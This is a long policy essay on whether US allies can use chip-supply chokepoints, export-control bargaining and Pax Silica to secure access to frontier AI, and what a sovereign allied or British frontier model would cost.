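| Asset | Allied position | Time for the United States to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker | Ten years or more |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan has about 90% | Five to ten years |
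| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea have about 80% | Three to five years |
| Photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals used to print circuits | Japanese companies have about 90% | Two to five years |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Ajinomoto of Japan has more than 95% | Two to four years |
| Data-centre sites and power | Many countries compete to offer them | One to three years |

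ASML's EUV machines print the finest circuits with light they make by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The company shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only in 2019. China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had a prototype that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips, and that people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

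The United States is replacing some of the other assets, mainly by persuading allied companies to build factories in America. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. In January 2026 Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips and AI equipment. Micron, an American company, already supplies high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors fast enough that they don't sit idle.

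Japan once used its chemical exports to pressure another American ally, South Korea. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on exports to South Korea of photoresists, hydrogen fluoride and a third material. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their factories running with stockpiles, other suppliers and the shipments that Japanese officials still approved, while the South Korean government paid local companies to develop substitutes. Japan lifted the controls in 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed a settlement. By then Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride had lost much of their Korean business.

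Data-centre sites are valuable to American companies mostly because they save time. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calculates that a one-year delay would cost a US facility more than doubling its electricity price would. Losing typical state tax breaks would cost about 60% as much as the delay. Cheap land and labour matter little, because most of the money goes on computing equipment that costs much the same everywhere. An ally that could connect a site to the grid within months would therefore have something to offer, but so would any other country that could do the same.

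Allied governments have less control over their other assets. They can't stop researchers from moving to San Francisco, and many have already gone. Brookings sees industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, whose manufacturers have the robots and operating data. But private companies own that data and can sell it to American developers without asking for anything on their country's behalf.

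Foreign customers also give American companies a reason to oppose cut-offs, as the June episode suggested. That protection may weaken if computing power becomes very scarce. Juijn, who co-wrote the *Europe 2031* scenario, argues in Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* that American providers would then have little incentive to keep serving Europeans. A developer that can sell all its capacity to Americans loses nothing by turning Europeans away. Developers still want foreign sales for now, so the argument depends on demand for chips continuing to exceed the supply.

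### What Britain holds

Britain's best-known chip company is Arm, in Cambridge. Arm designs the basic architecture of the processors in nearly all smartphones and of those that manage the work of the AI chips in many AI servers. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought Arm in 2016 and still owns nearly 90% of it. The remaining shares trade in New York. The British government can restrict Arm's exports and could block another takeover, but it can't tell the company whom to favour. Withholding new designs would also hurt American companies only slowly, because Nvidia, Amazon and Google already have licences and working chips, and could move to other architectures over several years.

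Google DeepMind's London researchers probably contribute more to American AI, but Google owns their work and could move many of the jobs. Chatham House warns middle powers to be careful not to lose control of promising companies. The warning comes late for Britain, which has already lost control of Arm and DeepMind. DeepMind might have become a British rival to OpenAI if it had found enough money at home, but few British investors in 2014 would have paid for a decade of research with little revenue.

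Britain also has assets outside AI. The Bennett School at Cambridge University (2026) points out that Britain handles roughly 38% of the world's foreign exchange trading, which gives its regulators unusual influence over finance. But using that influence to punish American banks would drive business out of London. American forces also use British bases, including the early-warning radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, but Britain benefits from the same radar and relies on American missiles for its nuclear deterrent. These ties give Washington reasons to keep Britain friendly, but they are much less useful as threats.

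### How Washington controls Dutch and Taiwanese exports

American export controls can cover goods that foreigners make abroad and sell to other foreigners. The controls generally apply to a foreign product if controlled American components make up more than 25% of its value, but the Commerce Department can lower that threshold, even to zero. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can also cover a product with no American parts if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment to make it.

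In 2020 the Commerce Department used this rule to require a US licence for chips that TSMC made in Taiwan for Huawei. It could do so because TSMC's factories use American machines and its customers design chips with American software. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei in May and stopped deliveries in September, although Huawei had provided about 14% of its revenue the year before. TSMC could not have replaced the American machines, so refusing to comply would have put its whole business at risk.

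The ASML case took longer, because American officials wanted the Dutch government to impose the restrictions itself. It began in 2018, when SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine. American officials lobbied the Dutch government against the sale, and according to the *Wall Street Journal*, one of them reminded Dutch diplomats that the machine could not work without American components. The Dutch government let ASML's export licence for the machine lapse in 2019, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. The most important American component is the light source, which comes from Cymer, a San Diego company. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, but Cymer's factory is still under American jurisdiction.

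In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted American sales of advanced chip-making equipment to China and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed to join the controls only in January 2023, after American equipment makers had complained of losing sales to foreign rivals, although the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the controls as coordinated with both countries. From September 2023 the Dutch required licences to export ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV.

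The United States then decided that the Dutch rules did not go far enough. In October 2023 it lowered the threshold for American parts to zero for some of ASML's older machines if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. ASML now needed an American licence to ship these machines, even though Dutch law did not restrict them. The American rule exempted countries with equivalent controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government adopted the American policy by requiring its own licences for the same machines, which returned the licensing decision to Dutch officials.

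The pattern recurred that December, when the Commerce Department issued a broad foreign direct product rule for chip-making equipment but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had similar controls. Bloomberg had reported in July that American officials had told allies the United States might use such a rule against companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. Washington probably gained more from threatening to override its allies than it would have from doing so.

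Coercion is only part of the explanation. Dutch intelligence agencies were themselves worried about Chinese espionage, and ASML had lost secrets to a former employee in China. The controls also left ASML with plenty of business in China, which still provided about 36% of its revenue in 2024. But Dutch decisions moved steadily towards what Washington wanted, and the Dutch are not known to have received any guarantee of access to American technology in return.

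To put pressure on the United States, the Netherlands could lawfully refuse export licences for ASML's machines, and no American statute could make it grant them. But most EUV machines go to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. To reduce the supply of Nvidia chips, the Dutch would have to cut off Taiwan, which has done them no harm. Unless ASML also withdrew maintenance, TSMC's existing machines would keep running for a while, which would delay the shortage for American developers. The United States could meanwhile stop Cymer from shipping light sources, and ASML would be unable to finish EUV machines for anyone.

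*The Long Peace That Isn’t*, by the blogger guywj, uses ASML as an example of how economic conflict between the United States and China falls hardest on middle powers with little leverage. ASML's machines may still have made Washington more patient with the Dutch, because it could not have bought them elsewhere. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, is one of the main advocates of using the bottlenecks allies control as a source of power. But in *The Awareness Gap* he doubts that restricting ASML's exports to slow AI down would serve Dutch or European interests, and calls it a "desperation move".

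### When is a threat credible?

Hirschman's account of trade and power compares what each side would lose if trade stopped. For AI, how long each side's losses would last also matters. A hypothetical example shows why duration matters and why several countries may succeed where one would fail.

Suppose Washington restricts allies' access to frontier models, and values the restriction at £50 billion because it expects this to keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile hands. The allies threaten to stop exporting a component that American AI chips need. If they stop exporting it and Washington keeps the restriction, both sides lose money until they find substitutes.

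| Invented figures | One country | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Allied loss from accepting the restriction | £8bn a year for 5 years = £40bn | £30bn a year for 3 years = £90bn |
| Allied loss from a complete break | £20bn a year for 5 years = £100bn | £50bn a year for 3 years = £150bn |
| American loss from a complete break | £30bn a year for 1 year = £30bn | £60bn a year for 4 years = £240bn |

The single country loses less per year than the United States, but it is in the weaker bargaining position. Another supplier can replace its component within a year, so a break would cost Washington £30 billion, less than the restriction is worth. Washington would therefore keep the restriction, and the country would lose £100 billion instead of £40 billion. Both sides can work this out, so the threat isn't credible.

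The coalition includes the other suppliers, so the United States needs four years to replace the component. The members also find their own substitutes sooner by sharing the work. Washington would now lose £240 billion to protect something it values at £50 billion, so it should give way. Carrying out the threat also makes sense for the coalition if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that Washington will back down at once. It would be risking £150 billion to avoid a certain loss of £90 billion, and with a 40% chance of success its expected loss is also £90 billion. The single country would need a chance above 60%, but there is almost no chance that Washington would back down at once for it.

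The coalition is fragile, however. If one member that can make the component leaves, the American loss might fall to £40 billion over a single year, and Washington could hold firm again. Washington would therefore gain by offering that member excellent access to models in exchange for leaving, and every member knows that the first to leave may get the best terms.

Retaliation in other fields also changes the result. If American tariffs cost the coalition another £40 billion a year for three years, a break would cost it £270 billion, and it would need a two-thirds chance of success. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht says he expects any serious allied challenge to meet this sort of response, such as tariffs on unrelated goods, an end to intelligence-sharing or pressure over Ukraine. He thinks no AI policy could prevent it. Countries that rely on American troops can't sensibly value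 their loss in money, so they may give way at an early hint of withdrawal.

The timing also favours Washington. It can have a hosted model switched off within hours, while an interruption in the supply of lithography machines might not reduce the number of AI chips for a year or more. Allied ministers would have to explain closed services and lost jobs to voters long before American officials did.

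China has shown that a chokepoint can change American policy. It refines about 80% of the world's rare earths, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026), and it restricted exports of some of them in April and October 2025. By November the Trump administration had agreed to lower some tariffs and to suspend for a year a rule extending export controls to many more Chinese companies. But one government controlled the supply, substitutes were years away, and China does not depend on the United States for its defence. No American ally meets all three conditions.

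Allies have sometimes held together under American pressure. Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order* describes how European leaders stood by Denmark in 2026 when President Trump threatened to invade Greenland and to impose tariffs on countries that opposed him. Trump gave up on owning the island and accepted an enhanced security pact after financial markets reacted violently and European leaders said they were ready to retaliate. The market reaction may have mattered more than the threat of retaliation. Defending a fellow member's territory is also a much simpler cause to unite around than access to an AI model that some European governments already have.

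Allies showed less solidarity with Brazil. Most American allies kept quiet when Trump imposed 50% tariffs on it over the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro (Taipei Times, 2026). Since 2023, the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument has allowed it to restrict trade with a country that tries to coerce it. But a qualified majority of member states must first agree that coercion is taking place, and the EU has never used the law. The law also can't bind Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, which hold most of the assets that a coalition would need.

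### What Pax Silica members promise

The United States has its own arrangement for pooling these assets, Pax Silica, which is meant to secure minerals, chips and other AI inputs without relying on China. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025, and Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories. The Netherlands attended the first summit but signed only in June 2026, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), an Indian news agency report.

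Pax Silica's founding declaration is not binding. The text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, sets out shared aims such as reducing "coercive dependencies", screening investments and keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". On access, signatories say only that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The declaration mentions frontier models as an area for partnership, but doesn't name any models, define a trusted partner or give a member any remedy if another withholds something.

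At a summit in Washington in June 2026, American officials offered members $50 million in foreign aid, a training programme with Stanford University and the Pax Pass, a scheme to help AI supply-chain goods move between countries. The State Department had already announced a $250 million fund in March. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of one large data centre.

The same summit took place while the licence requirement on Fable and Mythos was in force. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members of Pax Silica for six months, but they lost access to Fable on 12 June like everyone else. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the EU had joined, and presented this as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. The next day Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations only. Axios reported that in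 early July the Commission was still hoping for access to Mythos, though it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work.

Helberg saw no contradiction between the alliance and the cut-off. He told the *South China Morning Post* that Washington had wanted to prevent cyberattacks on its allies' infrastructure as well as its own (Seth 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead*). This is a legitimate reason for caution, but it implies that American officials decide what is good for their partners' security without consulting them. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked in Axios that partners be included in the process so that they could apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

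Washington has since asked more of members. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc 2026) describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters obtained in August. The letter, addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a related statement on AI in June, called signing Pax Silica "a commitment" incompatible with joining China's rival organisation. Kazakhstan was then the only country in both. The condition would be easy for most allies to accept, since few wanted to join a Chinese bloc, but it would also take away an alternative they might have used in bargaining.

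On 15 November Britain and nine other members, including the United States, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The signatories agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, and call protecting them "a shared endeavor". They propose working groups on policy, adoption, supply chains, logistics hubs and security. The declaration gives members no right to use American models. Its definition of sensitive technology includes the means of producing it, which would cover lithography machines, but neither the Netherlands nor the EU signed.

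Allies therefore promised to help protect the supply chain without any guarantee of model access in return. Some got access anyway when Fable returned worldwide in July and Britain's testers regained early access to models in October, but there's no public evidence that Pax Silica membership contributed to either decision. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were joining the initiative, working with the American system where they could and building around it where they could not. That is a reasonable use of a non-binding agreement, provided ministers don't assume it guarantees access.

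### Indispensable partners or captive customers?

Leicht sees an exchange of technologies as the most promising basis for alliances with a US government that cares less about shared values. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, he describes a bargain in which allies provide chip-making, minerals and advanced production in return for access to American software and AI infrastructure. He proposed something similar earlier in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, where he argues that a middle power must contribute something valuable enough to stop a great power from exploiting its dependence.

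His argument extends beyond chips. In the interview with Reed, he points out that if AI designs a cure for cancer, somebody still has to test it and build the factories to make it. The same applies to robots and weapons. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work, and he wants them to secure a place in it before American companies build their own capacity. He concedes that the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to bring the work home. He prefers this approach to a joint allied frontier model because such a model would be very expensive and probably won't happen.

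*Europe 2031* reaches a similar conclusion from a gloomier forecast, in which Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States has 80%, leaving Europeans with little leverage. Kaltheuner, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, summarises its remedy as "leverage through indispensability". Europe would build data centres with American cloud companies in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. The Netherlands, Germany and France would also form a small coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, without waiting for the whole EU. *Europe 2031* proposes that Europe host 15% of global AI computing power by 2031. Its *Compute Forecast* argues that a company or country would hesitate to cut off a continent that held half the world's total.

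Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published a tougher version in August 2026. The essay proposes that allies supply the United States with chips in return for frontier access on the same commercial terms as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. It argues that allies should be willing to supply China instead if Washington refused. It also suggests that they might eventually demand a means of destroying American data centres if the United States broke the deal.

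This plan's weakness is the threat behind it. The foreign direct product rule exists largely to stop sales to China, and allies that defied it could lose American parts, software and military protection together. They would also have to trust Beijing to share its best models, which it has no obligation to do. Allies that threatened to destroy data centres would be threatening an armed attack on a nuclear power that protects them. The essay is right, though, that Washington has no reason to offer anything in return to an ally that will support it whatever happens.

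Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads the EuroStack campaign for European technology, objects to the whole approach, arguing that building Europe's future around American companies would deepen their capture of its economy. EuroStack wants European governments and businesses to buy from European suppliers so that they have enough customers to grow. Kaltheuner is also sceptical, and stresses that the computing plan in *Europe 2031* is much less modest than its 15% target sounds. It comes with weaker labour protections and would need the support of a public that is deeply suspicious of AI.

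Caffarra's objection is most persuasive about data centres. If an American cloud company runs a centre in Frankfurt for German customers, closing it would mainly hurt Germans. The German government could seize the chips and run open-weight models on them, but that would not give it a usable copy of the latest American model. A centre that trained models for American companies, or served customers in America, would give its host country more influence. The *Europe 2031* plan, by Kaltheuner's account, focuses on running models instead of training them, which gives Europe more computing capacity but less bargaining power than training would.

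Her objection is weaker for chips, memory and machinery. SK Hynix does not become a captive customer by selling memory to Nvidia, and a European boycott of American AI would not strengthen ASML. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) finds that chokepoints are valuable in almost every future it considers, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Allies can buy more from local suppliers and still protect these industries. The two approaches conflict mainly over funding and whether to welcome American data centres.

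Few countries have a chokepoint, and nobody knows which company will be the next ASML. Those that have one might get more from it by making smaller demands. Stopping exports to the United States would be ruinous for an ally, but declining to tighten controls on China beyond existing rules would do it much less harm. Washington could still impose its own rules, as it did in 2023, but it has repeatedly preferred allied governments to act themselves. When it next asks the Dutch, Japanese or South Korean government for stricter controls, that government could ask in return for a written commitment on access to frontier models.

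## Could allies build their own frontier AI?

Rich allies could probably build a frontier model if they spent several hundred billion dollars together, but no government has proposed spending close to that much. Current European and British plans would pay for useful computing capacity and for models some way behind the best. Nearly all of this would still depend on American chips.

### What a frontier model costs in 2026

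Anthropic's accounts, which it had to disclose before selling shares to the public, show the cost of building frontier AI unusually clearly. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Of this, $2.4 billion went on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and the company's own use of Claude, which a newcomer would have to match before it had any customers.

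The very low costs reported for some models usually cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. A developer that learns what worked at the frontier can skip many of the experiments, so it can copy a frontier model for much less than the original cost to develop.

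Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that an allied project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips over four years. Running them would take 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, roughly a sixth of Britain's average electricity demand.

Most researchers who know how to train frontier models work for American companies, even when they live in allied countries. Shehadi reports that Anthropic is opening London offices for 800 people and that OpenAI is doubling its London staff from 200. Leicht expects an allied project to pay each of its 150 senior researchers $5 million to $8 million a year.

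Data is cheaper but still costs money. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

The hardest cost to bear is replacing models, because developers do it within months and use more computing power each time. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. That spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold. Anthropic can pay part of its bill from sales, which came to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A public project would need more money from taxpayers every year until it found customers.

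### Europe's gigafactories and American spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They spent more than $210 billion between July and September alone.

In July the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. The programme should cost about €30 billion ($34 billion), an amount the four American companies spend in roughly 15 days. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion and private investors the rest. Only about €1 billion had been committed when bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

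Comparing total spending exaggerates Europe's disadvantage, because the American companies are building for billions of customers as well as for research. Chip counts are a fairer comparison. Seven gigafactories would hold at least 700,000 chips, less than a quarter of what Leicht thinks one frontier developer would need, and no single developer could use them all. The gigafactories would still more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres, according to KSL's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. That would help European universities and companies train smaller models and run open-weight ones. But electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, so the same budget buys less computing.

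American spending may not keep growing at this rate. In *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), PYMNTS calculates that the four companies and Oracle spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations generated. In a November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. But even if the four companies halved their spending, they would still invest ten times the gigafactory budget every year. Brookings (2026) therefore doubts that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each will make much difference.

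### A joint project for $500 billion

Leicht, who favours trading allied technology for access, estimates that it would cost allies about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model themselves.

| What the money would buy | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, installed in secure data centres | $275–300bn |
| Measures to limit public opposition, such as help with energy bills | $80bn |
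| Founders, researchers and engineers | $65bn |
| The most useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25bn |
| Supercomputers and rented computing until the new data centres open | $25bn |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | $13bn |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |

Leicht warns that he is not an expert on chips and data centres and that his numbers could be far off. Anthropic's contracts suggest that his largest item, chips and data centres at $69 billion to $75 billion a year, is about right. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five biggest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once fully delivered. If Anthropic keeps using about two-thirds of its computing for training, research and internal work, that share will cost about $68 billion a year. The comparison is rough because Anthropic has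 not published its total commitments, and outside estimates range from $518 billion to $807 billion depending on which contracts they count, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

Leicht told Reed in June 2026 that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost, which would bring the total to roughly $600 billion by December.

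Allies could afford the original sum. The EU, Canada and Australia, which Leicht considers the most likely members, would have to spend about 0.5% of their combined GDP each year. They would own the resulting company, as European governments owned much of Airbus, and could sell shares in it later. Leicht thinks the company could release a frontier model within about two years of starting.

He still doesn't expect it to happen, mainly because he can't imagine a finance ministry paying for such a speculative project. It would have no proven customers, and governments might have to push their own companies into using its models. It would also need American chips and, at first, American coding agents, which already do much of the work at frontier laboratories. Washington could withhold both, and would have a strong motive to if it feared allies would build an equivalent of Fable outside its control.

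Leicht would protect the project by using the allies' chokepoints in chip production. But he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they value their security ties with the United States too highly. Without them, the coalition would lack South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals, and Washington could still tempt the remaining members to leave.

Leicht also dismisses cheaper versions of the project, such as a "fast follower" that stays a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington withholds the best models, a follower can't study them and its own models will lack the abilities that matter most, while if Washington keeps selling them, allies can buy them instead. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on sovereign AI but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

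That worry is justified, because Leicht's two cases leave out a lot. Washington left older models available in June 2026, but might withdraw those too in a more serious dispute. A model six months behind the frontier would not help a bank find the flaws that Mythos can, but a hospital could still use it to draft letters. A fast follower is therefore worth having as insurance for ordinary work.

### Mistral, Cohere and the Korean models

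Europe's best-known candidate is Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. In September 2025, ASML led a $2 billion investment that valued the company at $14 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about five times that investment. Mistral runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU, but KSL reports that it has not kept pace with OpenAI or Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek.

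Canada's Cohere sells models that businesses and governments can run on their own servers. In April 2026 it agreed to a deal with Aleph Alpha, a German developer, which Fortune interpreted as a sign that middle powers were forming a counterweight to the United States and China. Leicht, however, thinks top researchers regard all these companies as failures and would not join a project built around them.

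South Korea has gone furthest in using the state to create a national model. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to develop one and gave them access to chips and data, with regular contests to eliminate the weakest. The first contest, in January 2026, showed how hard it is to define a domestic model. The ministry dropped the team led by Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because its model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The Korean programme also relies on American hardware. In October 2025 Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and companies.

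None of these developers has matched the best American models, but many customers don't need them to. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security, reliability and legal control matter more than cost. A defence ministry might reasonably prefer a weaker model that it can run in its own building to a stronger one that a foreign government can switch off.

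### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI (2026) calculated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 152 on the index, compared with 141 for OpenAI's open-weight model from August 2025.

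The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, at the upper end of the range AISI reported in August.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with published questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers also choose which results to advertise. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own figures showed the model beating Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests and matching or trailing it on the other 23 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). This was still impressive, since Fable had been out for only five weeks.

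A lag of a few months matters more when AI is improving quickly. At the doubling rate that AISI measured for cyber tasks, a model six months behind can only handle tasks less than half as long as those the best model can handle.

For routine work, a model's price may matter more than how far it lags behind the frontier. Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* (2026) cites data suggesting that DeepSeek V4 Pro offers about three-quarters of Fable 5's performance at less than a sixtieth of the cost.

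Chinese models carry security risks even for a ministry that runs them on its own servers and sends no data to China, because it is hard to know how a model will behave in every situation. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of training than sabotage, but the customer's code would be insecure in either case.

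Attackers can use these models too. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks for about $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Allies that rely on open models for defence would therefore have no better tools than criminals who download the same files.

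The supply of new models is also uncertain, because Chinese companies could stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba already keeps some of its most capable models closed, including Qwen3-Max, which customers can use only through a hosted service.

### A domestic model on American chips

If Mistral trained a model as good as Fable on Nvidia chips in France, the US government could not immediately cut off access to it, because Mistral would hold both the weights and the chips.

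Washington could still refuse to license the next shipment of chips. If frontier developers kept increasing their computing power fourfold a year, then after a year without deliveries Mistral would have about a quarter of what it needed to keep up. Its customers would still have a working service, but not a frontier one. A domestic model therefore protects a country much better against a sudden loss of service than against gradually falling behind the frontier.

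Mistral's engineers might also be using American coding agents to build their next model. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones, and a country can't stockpile hosted agents as it can chips. Switching to Huawei's scarcer chips would replace dependence on Washington with dependence on Beijing.

### What Britain means by AI sovereignty

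The British government has not tried to become self-sufficient. In a speech on 28 April 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, defined AI sovereignty as reducing over-dependence and making national priorities more resilient. The aim, in her words as quoted by Shehadi, was "greater control and greater leverage over the issues that matter most". She said this did not mean isolationism or going it alone. By her definition, Britain could be sovereign without a frontier model if it had something other countries needed.

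The main instrument is Sovereign AI, a £500 million government fund launched that month. Anthropic spends that much on computing in about six days. The fund invests in young companies and offers them time on British supercomputers and fast-track visas for researchers. It has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, a company valued at $5.1 billion and led by David Silver, a former DeepMind researcher. It has also invested in Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Google's parent company set up Isomorphic, so that investment may strengthen British science but will hardly reduce dependence on American companies.

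Britain's plans for computing power are also small. By June 2026 the government had promised £1.1 billion for AI hardware and had welcomed £6 billion of pledged investment in AI infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times. It has named five "AI growth zones", where data centres are supposed to get faster planning decisions and grid connections. Several had no private investor in April, according to Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs*.

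The best-known setback was Stargate UK, a data-centre project that OpenAI paused in April. OpenAI had announced it in September 2025 with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale, and had considered using up to 8,000 chips from early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later. City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reports that OpenAI blamed those two problems and promised to go ahead when conditions were right. Industrial electricity costs about four times as much in Britain as in Texas, so the first reason is believable. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*, Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, suspected that OpenAI was putting pressure on ministers and reducing its risks before selling shares to the public. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the magazine that the complaint about regulation was "laughable",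 given the rules elsewhere in Europe.

Stargate UK would not have made Britain much more independent. Even 31,000 chips would be about 1% of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs, and they were meant to run OpenAI's models. The pause deprived Britain of computing capacity for public services and national security, but not of a chance to build its own frontier AI.

Nscale has since lost another American customer. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft ended its involvement in the Essex project in October, and that the site's grid connection has slipped to the 2030s. Money alone would not quickly fix the grid delay.

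### Critics of the British approach

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister and former Meta executive, thinks Britain exaggerates what it can do. A few days before Kendall's speech, he called its debate on AI sovereignty "slightly dishonest" (Koopman, 2026, *Nick Clegg dismisses UK's sovereign AI push as 'dishonest'*). He argued that nobody in their right mind would train a large language model in Britain, because energy is too expensive and the government has sided with copyright holders. Clegg sits on the board of Nscale, which would benefit from cheaper power and friendlier rules for developers. He is right about the obstacles to training. But Kendall did not promise an all-British industry, so his criticism applies better to politicians who imply one than to her definition.

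The House of Commons science committee, by contrast, thinks Kendall's aim is too modest. In a report after the June cut-off, it argued that the American restrictions exposed the weakness of treating sovereignty as leverage. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that leverage "may not be sufficient" and called for a realistic plan to develop sovereign capabilities in critical areas, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. The cut-off supports her view, because British users lost access to Fable even though Britain had Arm, DeepMind's researchers and AISI.

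Onwurah's argument would be stronger if the committee had shown that Britain could build enough to do without American models. Siyi Liu, writing for the Bennett School at Cambridge University, calls total self-reliance in AI "an illusion" and would prefer countries to combine their specialities in small coalitions. Liu gives the example of French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies that each make a different part of the light-based components used in some advanced AI chips. Such coalitions make members harder to replace, but they do not give anyone a model to use if access to American ones is cut off.

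The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, recommended in an October 2026 letter to ministers that Britain keep its access to the best foreign systems while building some domestic capabilities, the Cyprus Mail reports. It also suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services, and putting one person in government in charge of AI sovereignty.

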